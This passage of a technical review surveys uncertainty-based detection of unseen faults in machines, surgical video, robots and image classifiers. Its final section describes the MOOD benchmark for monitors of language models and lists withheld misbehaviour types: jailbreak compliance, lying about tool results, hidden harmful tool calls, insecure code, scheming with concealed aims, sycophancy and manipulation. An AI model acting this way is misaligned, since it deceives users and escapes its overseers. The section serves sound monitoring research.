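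*Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) explains why an ensemble might help. Training data that contain only healthy machines and severe faults leave a gap between the two, and each network's decision boundary lies somewhere in that gap. A mild fault falls on different sides of different networks' boundaries, so their predictions differ.

In *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) used recordings from a chiller, a large cooling machine for buildings, which engineers had run with faults such as leaking refrigerant at four levels of severity. They trained a dropout classifier on only the healthy data and the most severe faults. It detected 100% of the most severe faults and 90%, 70% and 50% of those at the three successively milder levels, with false alarms on about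 6% of healthy data. Their score added the spread across dropout passes to the average probability of a fault, so some detections came from a high fault probability rather than from uncertainty.

A year later, the group asked whether larger ensembles would close the gap. In *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) built ensembles of decision trees and of neural networks, training each member on a random subset of the examples and sensors. When the ensembles used the usual rule of reporting the class with the highest average probability, adding members made them worse at detecting the mildest faults.

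Setting the threshold on healthy data to give a fixed false-alarm rate removed that decline. For large ensembles of decision trees, it raised detection of mild faults by about 15 points on the chiller data and about 35 on a wine dataset, where quality ratings stood in for severity. Weak members caused part of the problem. In one ensemble of 64, every member with error rates below 2% on the training distribution caught more of the mildest faults than the whole ensemble did.

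When Jin and colleagues added the standard deviation across ensemble members to the average probability, detection hardly changed, although the ensemble got better at naming the fault. They suggest that the average already reflects the members' disagreement. Dropout passes produced nearly identical detections, and running more of them made little difference.

They also tried one-class models. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, caught about half of the mildest chiller faults, much like the classifiers, but did far worse than they did on more severe faults. Examples of severe faults evidently help a detector recognise milder ones. In an August 2020 follow-up, *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, Jin, Tan and colleagues again concluded that ensembles can improve detection of mild anomalies if their designers avoid such pitfalls.

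These results don't carry over to new fault types, and the group did not claim they would. The group limited its 2020 study to mild versions of known faults because it suspected that the training data already contained some of the information needed to detect them.

### Adding a model of normal data

The 2019 chiller study by Jin and colleagues did include a new fault type. They withheld every recording of excess oil, at any severity, from training, and the dropout classifier flagged only 13.3% of those recordings. That is about twice its false-alarm rate on healthy data, but much less than the 50% it flagged among the mildest faults of known types.

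They then trained the network to reconstruct the sensor readings of healthy machines from its inner features, as well as to name the fault. This was meant to keep information that doesn't help to separate the known classes but might reveal a new one. With the added task, the classifier's score flagged 99.9% of the excess-oil recordings, with slightly fewer false alarms than before. Detection of the mildest known faults rose by much less, from 50% to 62%.

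The increase from 13.3% to 99.9% is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it comes from a test with only one withheld fault. The second task, on handwritten digits, left almost no room for improvement because the plain dropout classifier already flagged 99.8% of unfamiliar digits. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the comparison model that only reconstructs healthy data detected excess oil, with 4.3% in its table and 43.3% in its text.

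Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a similar combination for time series in *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction*. They trained a classifier to recognise four kinds of artificial anomaly, which they made by replacing, flipping, stretching or jittering part of a normal signal. Because such a classifier can fail on real anomalies that look like none of the four, they paired it with a network that reconstructs what the signal would normally look like. They used the classifier to select which parts of the input to hide from that network.

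One study tested a classifier combined with a reconstruction network on real anomalies in 314 datasets from medicine, industry and other fields. On the 250 datasets of one benchmark, F1 was 48.0% for the classifier alone, 39.0% for the better of two reconstruction networks alone and 52.8% for the combination. On the remaining 64, the figures were 37.7%, 35.0% and 49.1%. Because training used only artificial anomalies, every real one was new in some sense. But some real anomalies probably resemble the artificial ones closely, and these averages do not separate them from the rest. The combination outputs an anomaly score rather than a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, so the result supports using this design to raise alarms more than to diagnose faults.

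### Engines in new conditions

*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used recordings from a Volvo car engine on a test bench. The faults were errors in three sensors and a leak in the intake manifold. Competitors received about four hours of driving data with only a few sizes of each fault. The organisers tested their systems on 8.5 hours of data with other fault sizes and, in some cases, the opposite sign. For example, the manifold pressure sensor's faulty readings were all too low in the training data, but some were too high in the test data.

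The test included no new fault types, although all six systems could answer "unknown". The organisers counted that answer separately because they considered it better than naming the wrong fault. The table shows how often each system raised false alarms, detected faults, and ranked the right fault first after detecting one.

| System | False alarms | Faults detected | Right fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
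| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Detection remained much more reliable than diagnosis. In an extreme case reported for system 6, an airflow sensor read 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% too low, and none of these faults had appeared in training. The system detected at least 97% of each fault but named them correctly 0%, 96%, 0% and 100% of the time, respectively. Testing only at 5% and 15% would have suggested that it handled new fault sizes well.

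On new sizes, System 4 tended either to name the right fault or to answer "unknown", so its 68% score understates how useful it would be to a mechanic.

Jung and colleagues think the false alarms probably came from changes in air temperature and pressure between recordings. These changes were new but harmless, yet systems 3, 5 and 6 apparently responded to them as they should have responded to a fault.

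Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, try to use uncertainty to prevent false alarms. They train an ensemble of models on fault-free data to predict a sensor's readings. A large gap between the predicted and actual readings triggers an alarm, unless the models disagree strongly, in which case the system draws no conclusion. They take strong disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, where the prediction is unreliable.

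Each predictor should respond to some faults and ignore others. In the next table, a false alarm is a response to a fault the predictor should have ignored, and a missed fault is one it should have responded to but did not.

| System | False alarms, without → with the uncertainty check | Missed faults, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 9.1% → 2.2% | 23.0% → 43.8% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 4.7% → 4.0% | 64.0% → 72.9% |
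| Car engine | 0.73% → 0.41% | 58.0% → 67.3% |

The check lowered detection by 9 to 21 percentage points. It barely changed the probability of a false alarm on fault-free data, which stayed at 1.2% for the tanks and fell from 3.8% to 3.7% for the truck and from 0.51% to 0.50% for the engine. Most of the alarms it suppressed were therefore on faulty machines. Uncertainty did rise on faults that were absent from training, and the system responded by suppressing alarms.

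Mohammadi and colleagues accept this because their system diagnoses by elimination. A wrong alarm can rule out the true fault, while a missing alarm leaves it under consideration. Their measure of overall diagnostic error improved on all three systems. They acknowledge that the check could do harm if it misclassified important signs of a fault as a harmless change. For an operator worried about unseen faults, the obvious alternative is to report high uncertainty as a separate warning, as long as harmless changes don't trigger it too often.

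### A monitor for surgical video

The surgical monitor by Pham and colleagues (August 2026) uses decision trees to estimate the risk of failure from 22 measurements. These include the confidence of the network that outlines the instruments, the shape of the outline, its movement since the previous frame and the sharpness of the image.

To test the monitor on unseen problems, they degraded the video in six ways, including blur, noise and heavy compression, then trained the monitor on five of them and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.827 when all six were in training. AUROC ranged from 0.773 for compression to 0.912 for changed contrast. The entropy of the outlining network had an AUROC of 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

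The loss of only 0.013 may not hold for very different problems, because the withheld problems resembled others in training. When the evaluators withheld motion blur, for instance, Gaussian blur remained. A monitor trained only on clean video, without any of the six problems, scored 0.753, which is probably a better indication of how it would cope with something quite different. All of these figures come from three operations, too few to establish a difference as small as 0.013. The experiment also tested new causes of failure rather than new kinds, since every failure was a bad outline.

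The weakness of entropy was specific to the original network. When Pham and colleagues applied their monitor, without retraining, to SAM2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.988 and the monitor 0.930. SAM2 failed on 51% of frames, compared with 7% for the original network, but its output was usually uncertain when it failed.

### Robots after a change

Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These robots still fail often enough to need a monitor that can raise an alarm before a task goes wrong.

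Some robot failure monitors are trained without any examples of failure, so every failure is new to them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The first check is aimed at erratic movement, and the second at cases where the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing.

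Other monitors learn from the outcomes of past runs. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested whether such a monitor still works after an unannounced change. They used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four models. The monitor's AUROC was 0.62 on the task it had learned from. When both the task and the version of the robot's model changed, it fell to 0.536, barely better than chance. The monitor was already weak before the change, perhaps because it had only ten runs to learn from.

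The monitor no longer ranked failures above successes, so adjusting the alarm threshold would not have helped. Jadhav and colleagues instead refitted the monitor's last layer after every run, once they knew whether the robot had succeeded. This raised the AUROC to 0.656. The method learns from failures only after they happen, so it offers little protection against the first failure of a new kind.

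The simulation experiments also tested a pure novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance from earlier successful runs, under dimmed lights, a moved camera, recoloured objects and worn grippers. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 over five sets of tasks, and on three of them it was higher than that of the monitor trained on failures. These are new conditions, not withheld types of failure, so the results show how a monitor performs under change in general.

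They scored each run only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task, a precaution that applies to any test on complete recordings. In the simulator, a failed run always continues until time is up, while a successful one stops early. On one set of tasks, an alarm based only on elapsed time would have caught every failure, with false alarms on 10% of successes. With scoring limited this way, elapsed time did no better than chance.

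### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

Dropout did poorly in every machine study that tested it. It trailed the ensembles on bearings, missed most of the excess-oil fault data and gave nearly identical answers from pass to pass on mild chiller faults. Hofman and colleagues found that it only matched a single network on ImageNet. Dropout doesn't take much compute to train, but there is little reason to expect it to reveal a new fault that an ordinary softmax classifier would miss.

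Results often depended as much on which fault type was withheld as on which method was used. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the top softmax probability detected all examples of one bearing fault and half the examples of another. Jalayer and colleagues' dropout network scored between 55% and 89% across the five faults. A study that withholds only one type, as the chiller study did, could get a result anywhere in such a range.

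The results differ most on whether a model's own uncertainty is worth using. Entropy from an ensemble detected over 90% of withheld bearing faults, and entropy was the best signal for SAM2, but it was useless for the other surgical network on degraded video. The quality of the uncertainty estimate cannot fully explain this difference, since both surgical results used the entropy of a single network. SAM2's entropy is high when it is wrong, whereas the other network often makes errors with low entropy.

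Measures that use information beyond the output probabilities did well in several of these cases, including Mahalanobis distance on bearings, reconstruction on the chiller and outline shape in surgery. However, these measures can also treat a new bearing, a change in the weather or a moved camera as unfamiliar. The bearing and chiller studies could not properly measure how often this happens, because none of them tested known faults on a second machine.

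## Why uncertainty can stay low on a new fault

An ensemble's entropy flagged most of the withheld bearing faults, yet the entropy of one surgical network did no better than chance on degraded video. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that failures like this follow from how classifiers learn. Training teaches a classifier to choose among known labels. Its uncertainty reflects how hard that choice is, and the choice can be easy even when every label is wrong. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the feature that the network uses to recognise dogs.

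Distances in feature space have a related weakness, because an input from a new class can have ordinary features. Li and colleagues conclude that no change to the scoring formula can fix this, and that the popular remedies don't either. Their experiments on photographs and text support some parts of that conclusion better than others.

### Features that cannot tell the new class apart

In their simplest test, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of familiar test images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Any sign of an animal is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a plot of its features, the dogs overlapped the cats almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Entropy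 or energy could hardly do much better, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

An ensemble's uncertainty may also stay low on a new fault. Its members all train on the same labels, and nothing in that training encourages them to learn features that distinguish the new fault from the known classes. One member might have such a feature by chance because of its random starting weights, but separately trained networks can still agree on the same wrong answer.

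Suppose a classifier is trained on healthy, imbalance and inner-ring fault data. It could recognise the inner-ring fault by its repeated impacts, which the other two conditions don't produce. A cracked gear tooth also produces repeated impacts, but at a different rate. If the rate wasn't needed to separate the three trained conditions, the network may have discarded it, and then no later layer can distinguish the cracked tooth from an inner-ring fault.

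*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, known as feature collapse, as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study a severe form that arises when all the training data come from one kind of source, such as tissue slides, satellite images or an industrial inspection line. Information that identifies the source is the same for every class, so it doesn't help the network choose a label, and it fades during training. The average features of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, and little variation remains outside them. In six of their eight datasets, the effective number of dimensions was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. Some of these networks accepted more than half of the images from completely different sources,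 at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

Bearing data from one test rig come from a single source in this sense. By analogy, a classifier trained on five known conditions might keep only four or five directions in which a recording could look unusual.

However, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with tighter class clusters were better at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with a correlation of 0.77. Tight clusters leave more empty space for a new input to land in. But features from those layers were less useful for learning new classes.

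Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite. Adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each example's features towards its class average, lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937 on CIFAR-10. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, and five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 0.921 to 0.945.

The three findings are compatible if tight clusters make a new class easier to detect when it falls between them and harder to detect when it falls on one. The averages of 100 known classes can span 99 dimensions, but those of five known faults can span only four. Most fault classifiers would therefore be closer to the networks that Yang and colleagues studied, though none of these studies tested vibration data.

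### How much the features have lost

To measure how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the features of familiar images from those of OOD images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no labelled OOD examples. They treat any shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as error that no detector using those features could avoid. Their hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, contains classes outside the 1,000 in ImageNet. The shortfall on this set was still above 5 points for the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data.

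A curved boundary might separate images that a straight one cannot, so "no detector" is too strong. The oracle can also look better than it should, because it partly learns to recognise the particular dataset it was fitted on, as Lee and Kang found with CIFAR-100. With ImageNet networks, their linear classifier was trained on half of an OOD dataset and had an AUROC of 0.989 on the other half, but 0.917 on OOD datasets it had never seen.

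A mistake in the test can also make a detector appear to miss a new class. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a document classifier whose detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and those training examples were still in the reference data that defined "familiar". With memos removed from both the training and the reference data, the AUROC was 0.911. Balachandran describes the finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because this kind of error disappears when the test is done properly. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a good reason to check whether the withheld fault is still in the reference set.

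The gap remained in the clean tests. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples of the new class reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. In the hardest case, where the withheld class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, detectors without examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with examples scored 0.88. The information needed to detect the new class was present in the data, but detectors without examples lacked the labels needed to pick it out.

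### Distances swamped by irrelevant features

A distance adds up differences over all the features, most of which may be unrelated to the new fault. For example, suppose each feature of a familiar recording independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a new fault shifts just one feature by 3. With that feature alone, the squared Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.97. With 199 more features that the fault does not affect, the shift still raises the average squared distance by 9, but the squared distance of a familiar recording now has a standard deviation of 20, and the AUROC falls to about 0.62.

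Li and colleagues found a loss of this kind in real networks. They computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top principal components (the directions in which the features vary most), and used the OOD images to choose how many to keep. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. For the two vision transformers, it gave nearly all of the improvement that a better detector could have achieved.

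Which components to use depends on the kind of unfamiliar input the detector has to catch. The 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. An engineer with no recordings of the next fault can't know which components to use. Some versions of the distance are designed to discount irrelevant features using familiar data alone, but on ImageNet-OOD they brought little or no improvement for vision transformers.

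Mahalanobis distance still caught almost every withheld bearing fault in the study by Song, Lee and colleagues. Those faults shifted either many features or a few by a large amount, so the irrelevant features did not prevent detection. The method might catch fewer faults that shift only a few features slightly.

### Uncertain about the familiar, certain about the new

A familiar input can be hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and people have annotated which ones. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these images than about other familiar ones. Uncertainty separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6.

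For a machine, the equivalent might be a recording with both imbalance and a worn bearing. Each label partly fits, so the classifier may give each a probability of one half, which produces high entropy even though both faults are common in its training data. A few recordings like this can raise the alarm threshold above the entropy of a new fault, as in the earlier example with five noisy recordings. In principle, an ensemble's mutual information avoids the problem, since it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

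A new input is more dangerous when the network easily assigns it to a known class. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Large networks can fail in the same way. On images of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, every logit-based score performed at about chance level in detecting that the images were out-of-distribution (OOD). Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the top softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

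Their text experiment is harder to interpret. They used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false-alarm rate, four uncertainty scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so BART's uncertainty may have been low because its answers were correct. On a dataset adapted from question answering, the scores missed 83% to 88%.

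Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. Many networks, including ResNets, use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data, such a network becomes a straight-line function of its input. If the difference between two logits grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the top probability is 98% at a distance of 20 and above 99.9999% at 100. For example, if a classifier has learned that strong vibration at shaft speed indicates imbalance, it might be very confident that a new fault is imbalance when the fault shakes the machine five times harder at the same frequency.

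Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained two kinds of ensemble, a dropout network, and an evidential network on 250 to 10,000 synthetic points. The points came from two classes scattered around a centre, and the true probabilities were known. Almost everywhere far from the training data, the networks gave probabilities near 1 and uncertainty near 0. Adding members to an ensemble does not help if they all extend the same trend from the same outermost points. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function sometimes raised the uncertainty, but not consistently.

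Two models that are not neural networks did better. A Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on how similar the input is to the training points, gave probabilities near one half and high uncertainty far from the data. A Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of each class, did the same, although its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew. The inputs had only two dimensions, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their datasets. On one dataset, the networks' extreme probabilities also matched the true ones at the edge of the familiar data, but only because the networks happened to extrapolate correctly.

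A simple score can still flag a new fault. If the fault shares some features with one known fault and some with another, the probabilities will split between them. If it shares few features with any, all the logits may be small. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that scores sensitive to the size of the logits or features were generally more reliable than others. In the results of Li and colleagues, this advantage depended on the OOD data. With a ResNet-50, the largest logit missed fewer textures than the top softmax probability did (54% versus 66%), but more ImageNet-OOD images (80% versus 77%).

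### Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data grow

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to distinguish a new input from a hard choice. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) made the classic case for it. In its experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on images far from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty did neither.

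Li and colleagues see a conflict between those two properties. With unlimited familiar data, only one set of weights remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input and cannot reveal new faults. To demonstrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer on features from a trained network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary last layer with fixed weights.

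A simple model makes it clearer when this happens. Give each feature one weight, with a prior variance of 1, and let the noise in the output also have a variance of 1. If the features are uncorrelated and zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in training recording i, the remaining variance of weight j is

vⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²)

Suppose a feature equals 1 or −1 in every familiar recording. The variance of its weight is 0.01 after 99 recordings and 0.0001 after 9,999. If a feature instead equals 0 in every familiar recording, the variance of its weight stays at 1 however many recordings there are. More familiar recordings therefore reduce uncertainty only about the weights of features that are nonzero in those recordings.

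So the 2017 finding and the later criticism can both be correct. A new fault could still raise epistemic uncertainty if it produces energy in a frequency band where the machine has always been silent and the network has kept a feature for that band. After feature collapse, though, the network may have few such unused features left. If the training set is large, a fault that produces an unusual mixture of familiar vibrations would not raise epistemic uncertainty. The experiment by Li and colleagues treated only the last layer as uncertain, so it shows little about a full ensemble, whose members can learn different features.

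Larger models can lower epistemic uncertainty too. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, averaged them in groups and measured how much the groups disagreed. As the groups grew, their averages converged and the disagreement on photographs of house numbers disappeared. Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may average over its own parts in a similar way, and wider networks trained on handwritten digits did disagree less with one another.

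The effect on detection was small. AUROC fell slowly as the groups of CIFAR-10 networks grew, but rose slightly for the wider digit networks. Uncertainty can drop on all inputs without worsening their ranking, as long as it drops more on familiar ones. An engineer who replaces a small network with a larger one should still reset the alarm threshold, because the old threshold may be too high for any input to reach.

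### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

If training gives the network no reason to be uncertain about new classes, engineers can supply one. Outlier exposure adds a second dataset of unrelated examples and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them:

L = L_familiar + α · L_outlier

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by α, is lowest when the network gives each of the K known labels a probability of 1/K on every outlier. Li and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, with photographs of other classes as the outliers. Detection of new classes improved on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from any photograph.

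The method also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as blur or a different image source. For a machine, the equivalent would be known machine states at a new load or with a new sensor. A network trained to be uncertain about many unfamiliar things may also become uncertain about harmless changes like these and make less accurate diagnoses when they occur.

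Success on one benchmark also does not guarantee success on another. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that outlier exposure did best on the usual datasets but did not transfer well to a harder, large-scale one. Ray used house-number photographs to train the final stage of a detector and concluded that real outliers were important, but in the study's table, leaving them out slightly raised the AUROC on house numbers, from 0.916 to 0.922.

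An extra "unknown" class is a more direct remedy, because it gives the classifier a correct label for inputs that fit no other class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class because they resemble cups, but it could not do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the unknown class.

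A maintenance team could fill such a class with recordings of loose bolts and damaged gears. The classifier would probably assign other kinds of loose part to this class, but it might still mistake a cracked bearing cage for a known bearing fault. Li and colleagues call this approach the most natural fix, provided the examples represent what the system will encounter later. That condition is at least partly realistic for a machine with a few well-understood ways to fail.

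### Combined scores and larger models

Feature-based and logit-based scores sometimes fail on different inputs, so adding them might help. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the top softmax probability on a common scale and summed them. For some models, the sum did better than either score alone on textures, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. When a new class has the same features as a known one, neither score helps distinguish them.

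Lee and Kang combined 13 measurements of the distances to the known classes, with weights fitted on OOD data. The fitting brought little improvement for the extra data and work it required. Compared with their unfitted score, the AUROC on OOD datasets left out of the fitting rose from 0.891 to 0.902 with ImageNet networks and fell from 0.808 to 0.804 with CIFAR-100 networks.

Larger pretrained models helped more. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the top softmax probability of a ResNet-50 missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images and 66% of textures. With a very large version of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on a large image collection, the misses fell to 56% and 48%. This supports pretraining as a remedy, but only a partial one, because a detector with similar rates would still miss about half of all new faults.

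Part of the gain may also come from models having already seen the test classes in training. Across 54 models, detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset from which the ImageNet-OOD images are drawn. Li and colleagues point out that these models' detection jumped while their accuracy barely changed.

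How much pretraining helps also depends on what is new. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2 on their single-source datasets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. DINOv2 missed 1% of images from other sources but 81% of images from withheld classes in the same source. Features that can distinguish a tissue slide from other pictures may not distinguish one type of tissue from another. A new bearing fault, recorded on the same machine with the same sensor, resembles a withheld class from the same source.

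### Why a better density model can detect less

A density model learns, without fault labels, how common each kind of recording is in the familiar data, and it gives rare recordings a high score. Li and colleagues show in one dimension that a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting novel recordings, even though rarity seems to be a direct measure of novelty.

In their example, familiar data follow N(0,1) and new, out-of-distribution (OOD) data follow N(2,1). The density model is N(μ,1), so a value's anomaly score increases with its distance from μ. Setting μ = 0 models the familiar data most accurately, but a familiar value of −2 then scores the same as a new value of 2. Detection improves as μ decreases below 0 because the highest scores increasingly go to large positive values, which are more common in the new data.

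The trick works only for someone who already knows where the new data will be. The table also includes the case where the new data follow N(−2,1) instead.

| Centre of the density model | AUROC, new data at +2 | AUROC, new data at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Far to the left | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If the familiar value is a sensor's usual reading, the accurate model detects a sensor that reads too high and one that reads too low equally well. The shifted model does slightly better on one and fails on the other. The accurate model is therefore safer for a fault that could go either way, which makes the example a weaker argument against density models than it first appears. The example still shows that an engineer cannot use accuracy on familiar data alone to determine which model will detect a given fault best. The best score is the ratio between the densities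 of the familiar data and the fault data, and familiar data supply only the first.

Real models behaved similarly. Li and colleagues modelled ImageNet features with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with an identity matrix. As they did so, the model described familiar images less well but got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. In another test, a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from images) did reasonably well on plants and animals but failed badly on textures, because it could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on them.

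Reconstruction helped reveal the withheld fault in the chiller study. A chiller has a limited number of sensors whose readings are physically linked, and a fault that breaks those links is hard to reconstruct from healthy patterns. But a model flexible enough to reproduce almost any vibration signal might reproduce a new fault as well as it reproduces healthy signals.

### Training that keeps more of the input

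Engineers can also try to prevent feature collapse in the first place. One approach requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs themselves. With h(x) for the features of input x, and d for a distance between inputs, the condition is

a · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · d(x, x′)

The lower limit stops different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from producing large changes in the features. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial for engineers, describes two ways to encourage both limits. A gradient penalty increases the training loss when the features respond too much or too little to a change in the input. Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and takes less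 compute. It needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the input is not lost.

The results are encouraging but modest. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the distance-preserving network SNGP matches a deep ensemble at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with little more compute than one pass through a single network. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) added spectral normalisation to four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features. The correlation between their epistemic uncertainty and the error it was meant to predict rose by 0.10 to 0.11. That experiment measured error rather than novelty.

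*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the distance condition reduced collapse and improved OOD detection on simple tasks, but did not significantly improve detection on harder ones. Most of the benefit came from the residual connections, which many standard networks already have. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse in those tests, so the chiller result may not transfer to other data.

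Yang and colleagues use a pretrained model, DINOv2, as a teacher during training only. Their network has to predict the parts of DINOv2's features that do not help to separate the known classes, which keeps information that ordinary training would discard. With a ResNet-50, this reduced the share of images from other sources that were missed by 11 to 13 percentage points for three scores that use distances in feature space. On withheld classes from the same source, performance stayed level or improved slightly, so the method helps least with the kind of novelty that most resembles a new bearing fault.

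Preserving distances also requires a sensible distance measure, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes is hard to choose for inputs with many dimensions. For example, two recordings of the same healthy bearing that start half a vibration cycle apart are almost opposites when compared reading by reading, so a network that preserved that distance would treat them as very different. Comparing their frequency spectra removes this problem, but the spectrum may also discard the timing of the impacts, which could be the only sign of a new fault.

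## Language-model monitors tested on withheld misbehaviour

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model to score how likely each conversation is to be unsafe. Like an alarm on a machine, this guard model can correctly give a new kind of misbehaviour a high score without becoming uncertain. If it gives a low score, another detector has to flag the conversation as unfamiliar.

It is hard to test whether guard models already in use become less certain about kinds of failure they weren't trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that these models have been trained on vast safety datasets. Evaluators would first have to find several kinds of failure that those datasets don't cover, which is a research project in itself. Developers would then probably add the new failures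 to the next generation's training data, which would soon make the test useless.

### A benchmark with its own training set

Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), avoids the problem by training new guard models on a restricted dataset. The dataset contains 85,164 conversations built from a public set of requests to chat assistants. One language model wrote responses at a requested level of harm, and another scored how harmful they were. That score determined whether each conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. Seven types of misbehaviour are withheld from training for the test. The last column of the table gives the results of a leakage audit.

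| Withheld type | What the assistant does | Test conversations | Matches in guard training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request worded to get past its safety training | 583 | 2.9% |
| Tool deception | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent software function worked | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool use | Makes a harmful function call without telling the user | 1,488 | 0.7% |
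| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its visible reasoning while hiding the aim from the user | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards damaging choices | 1,499 | 7.8% |

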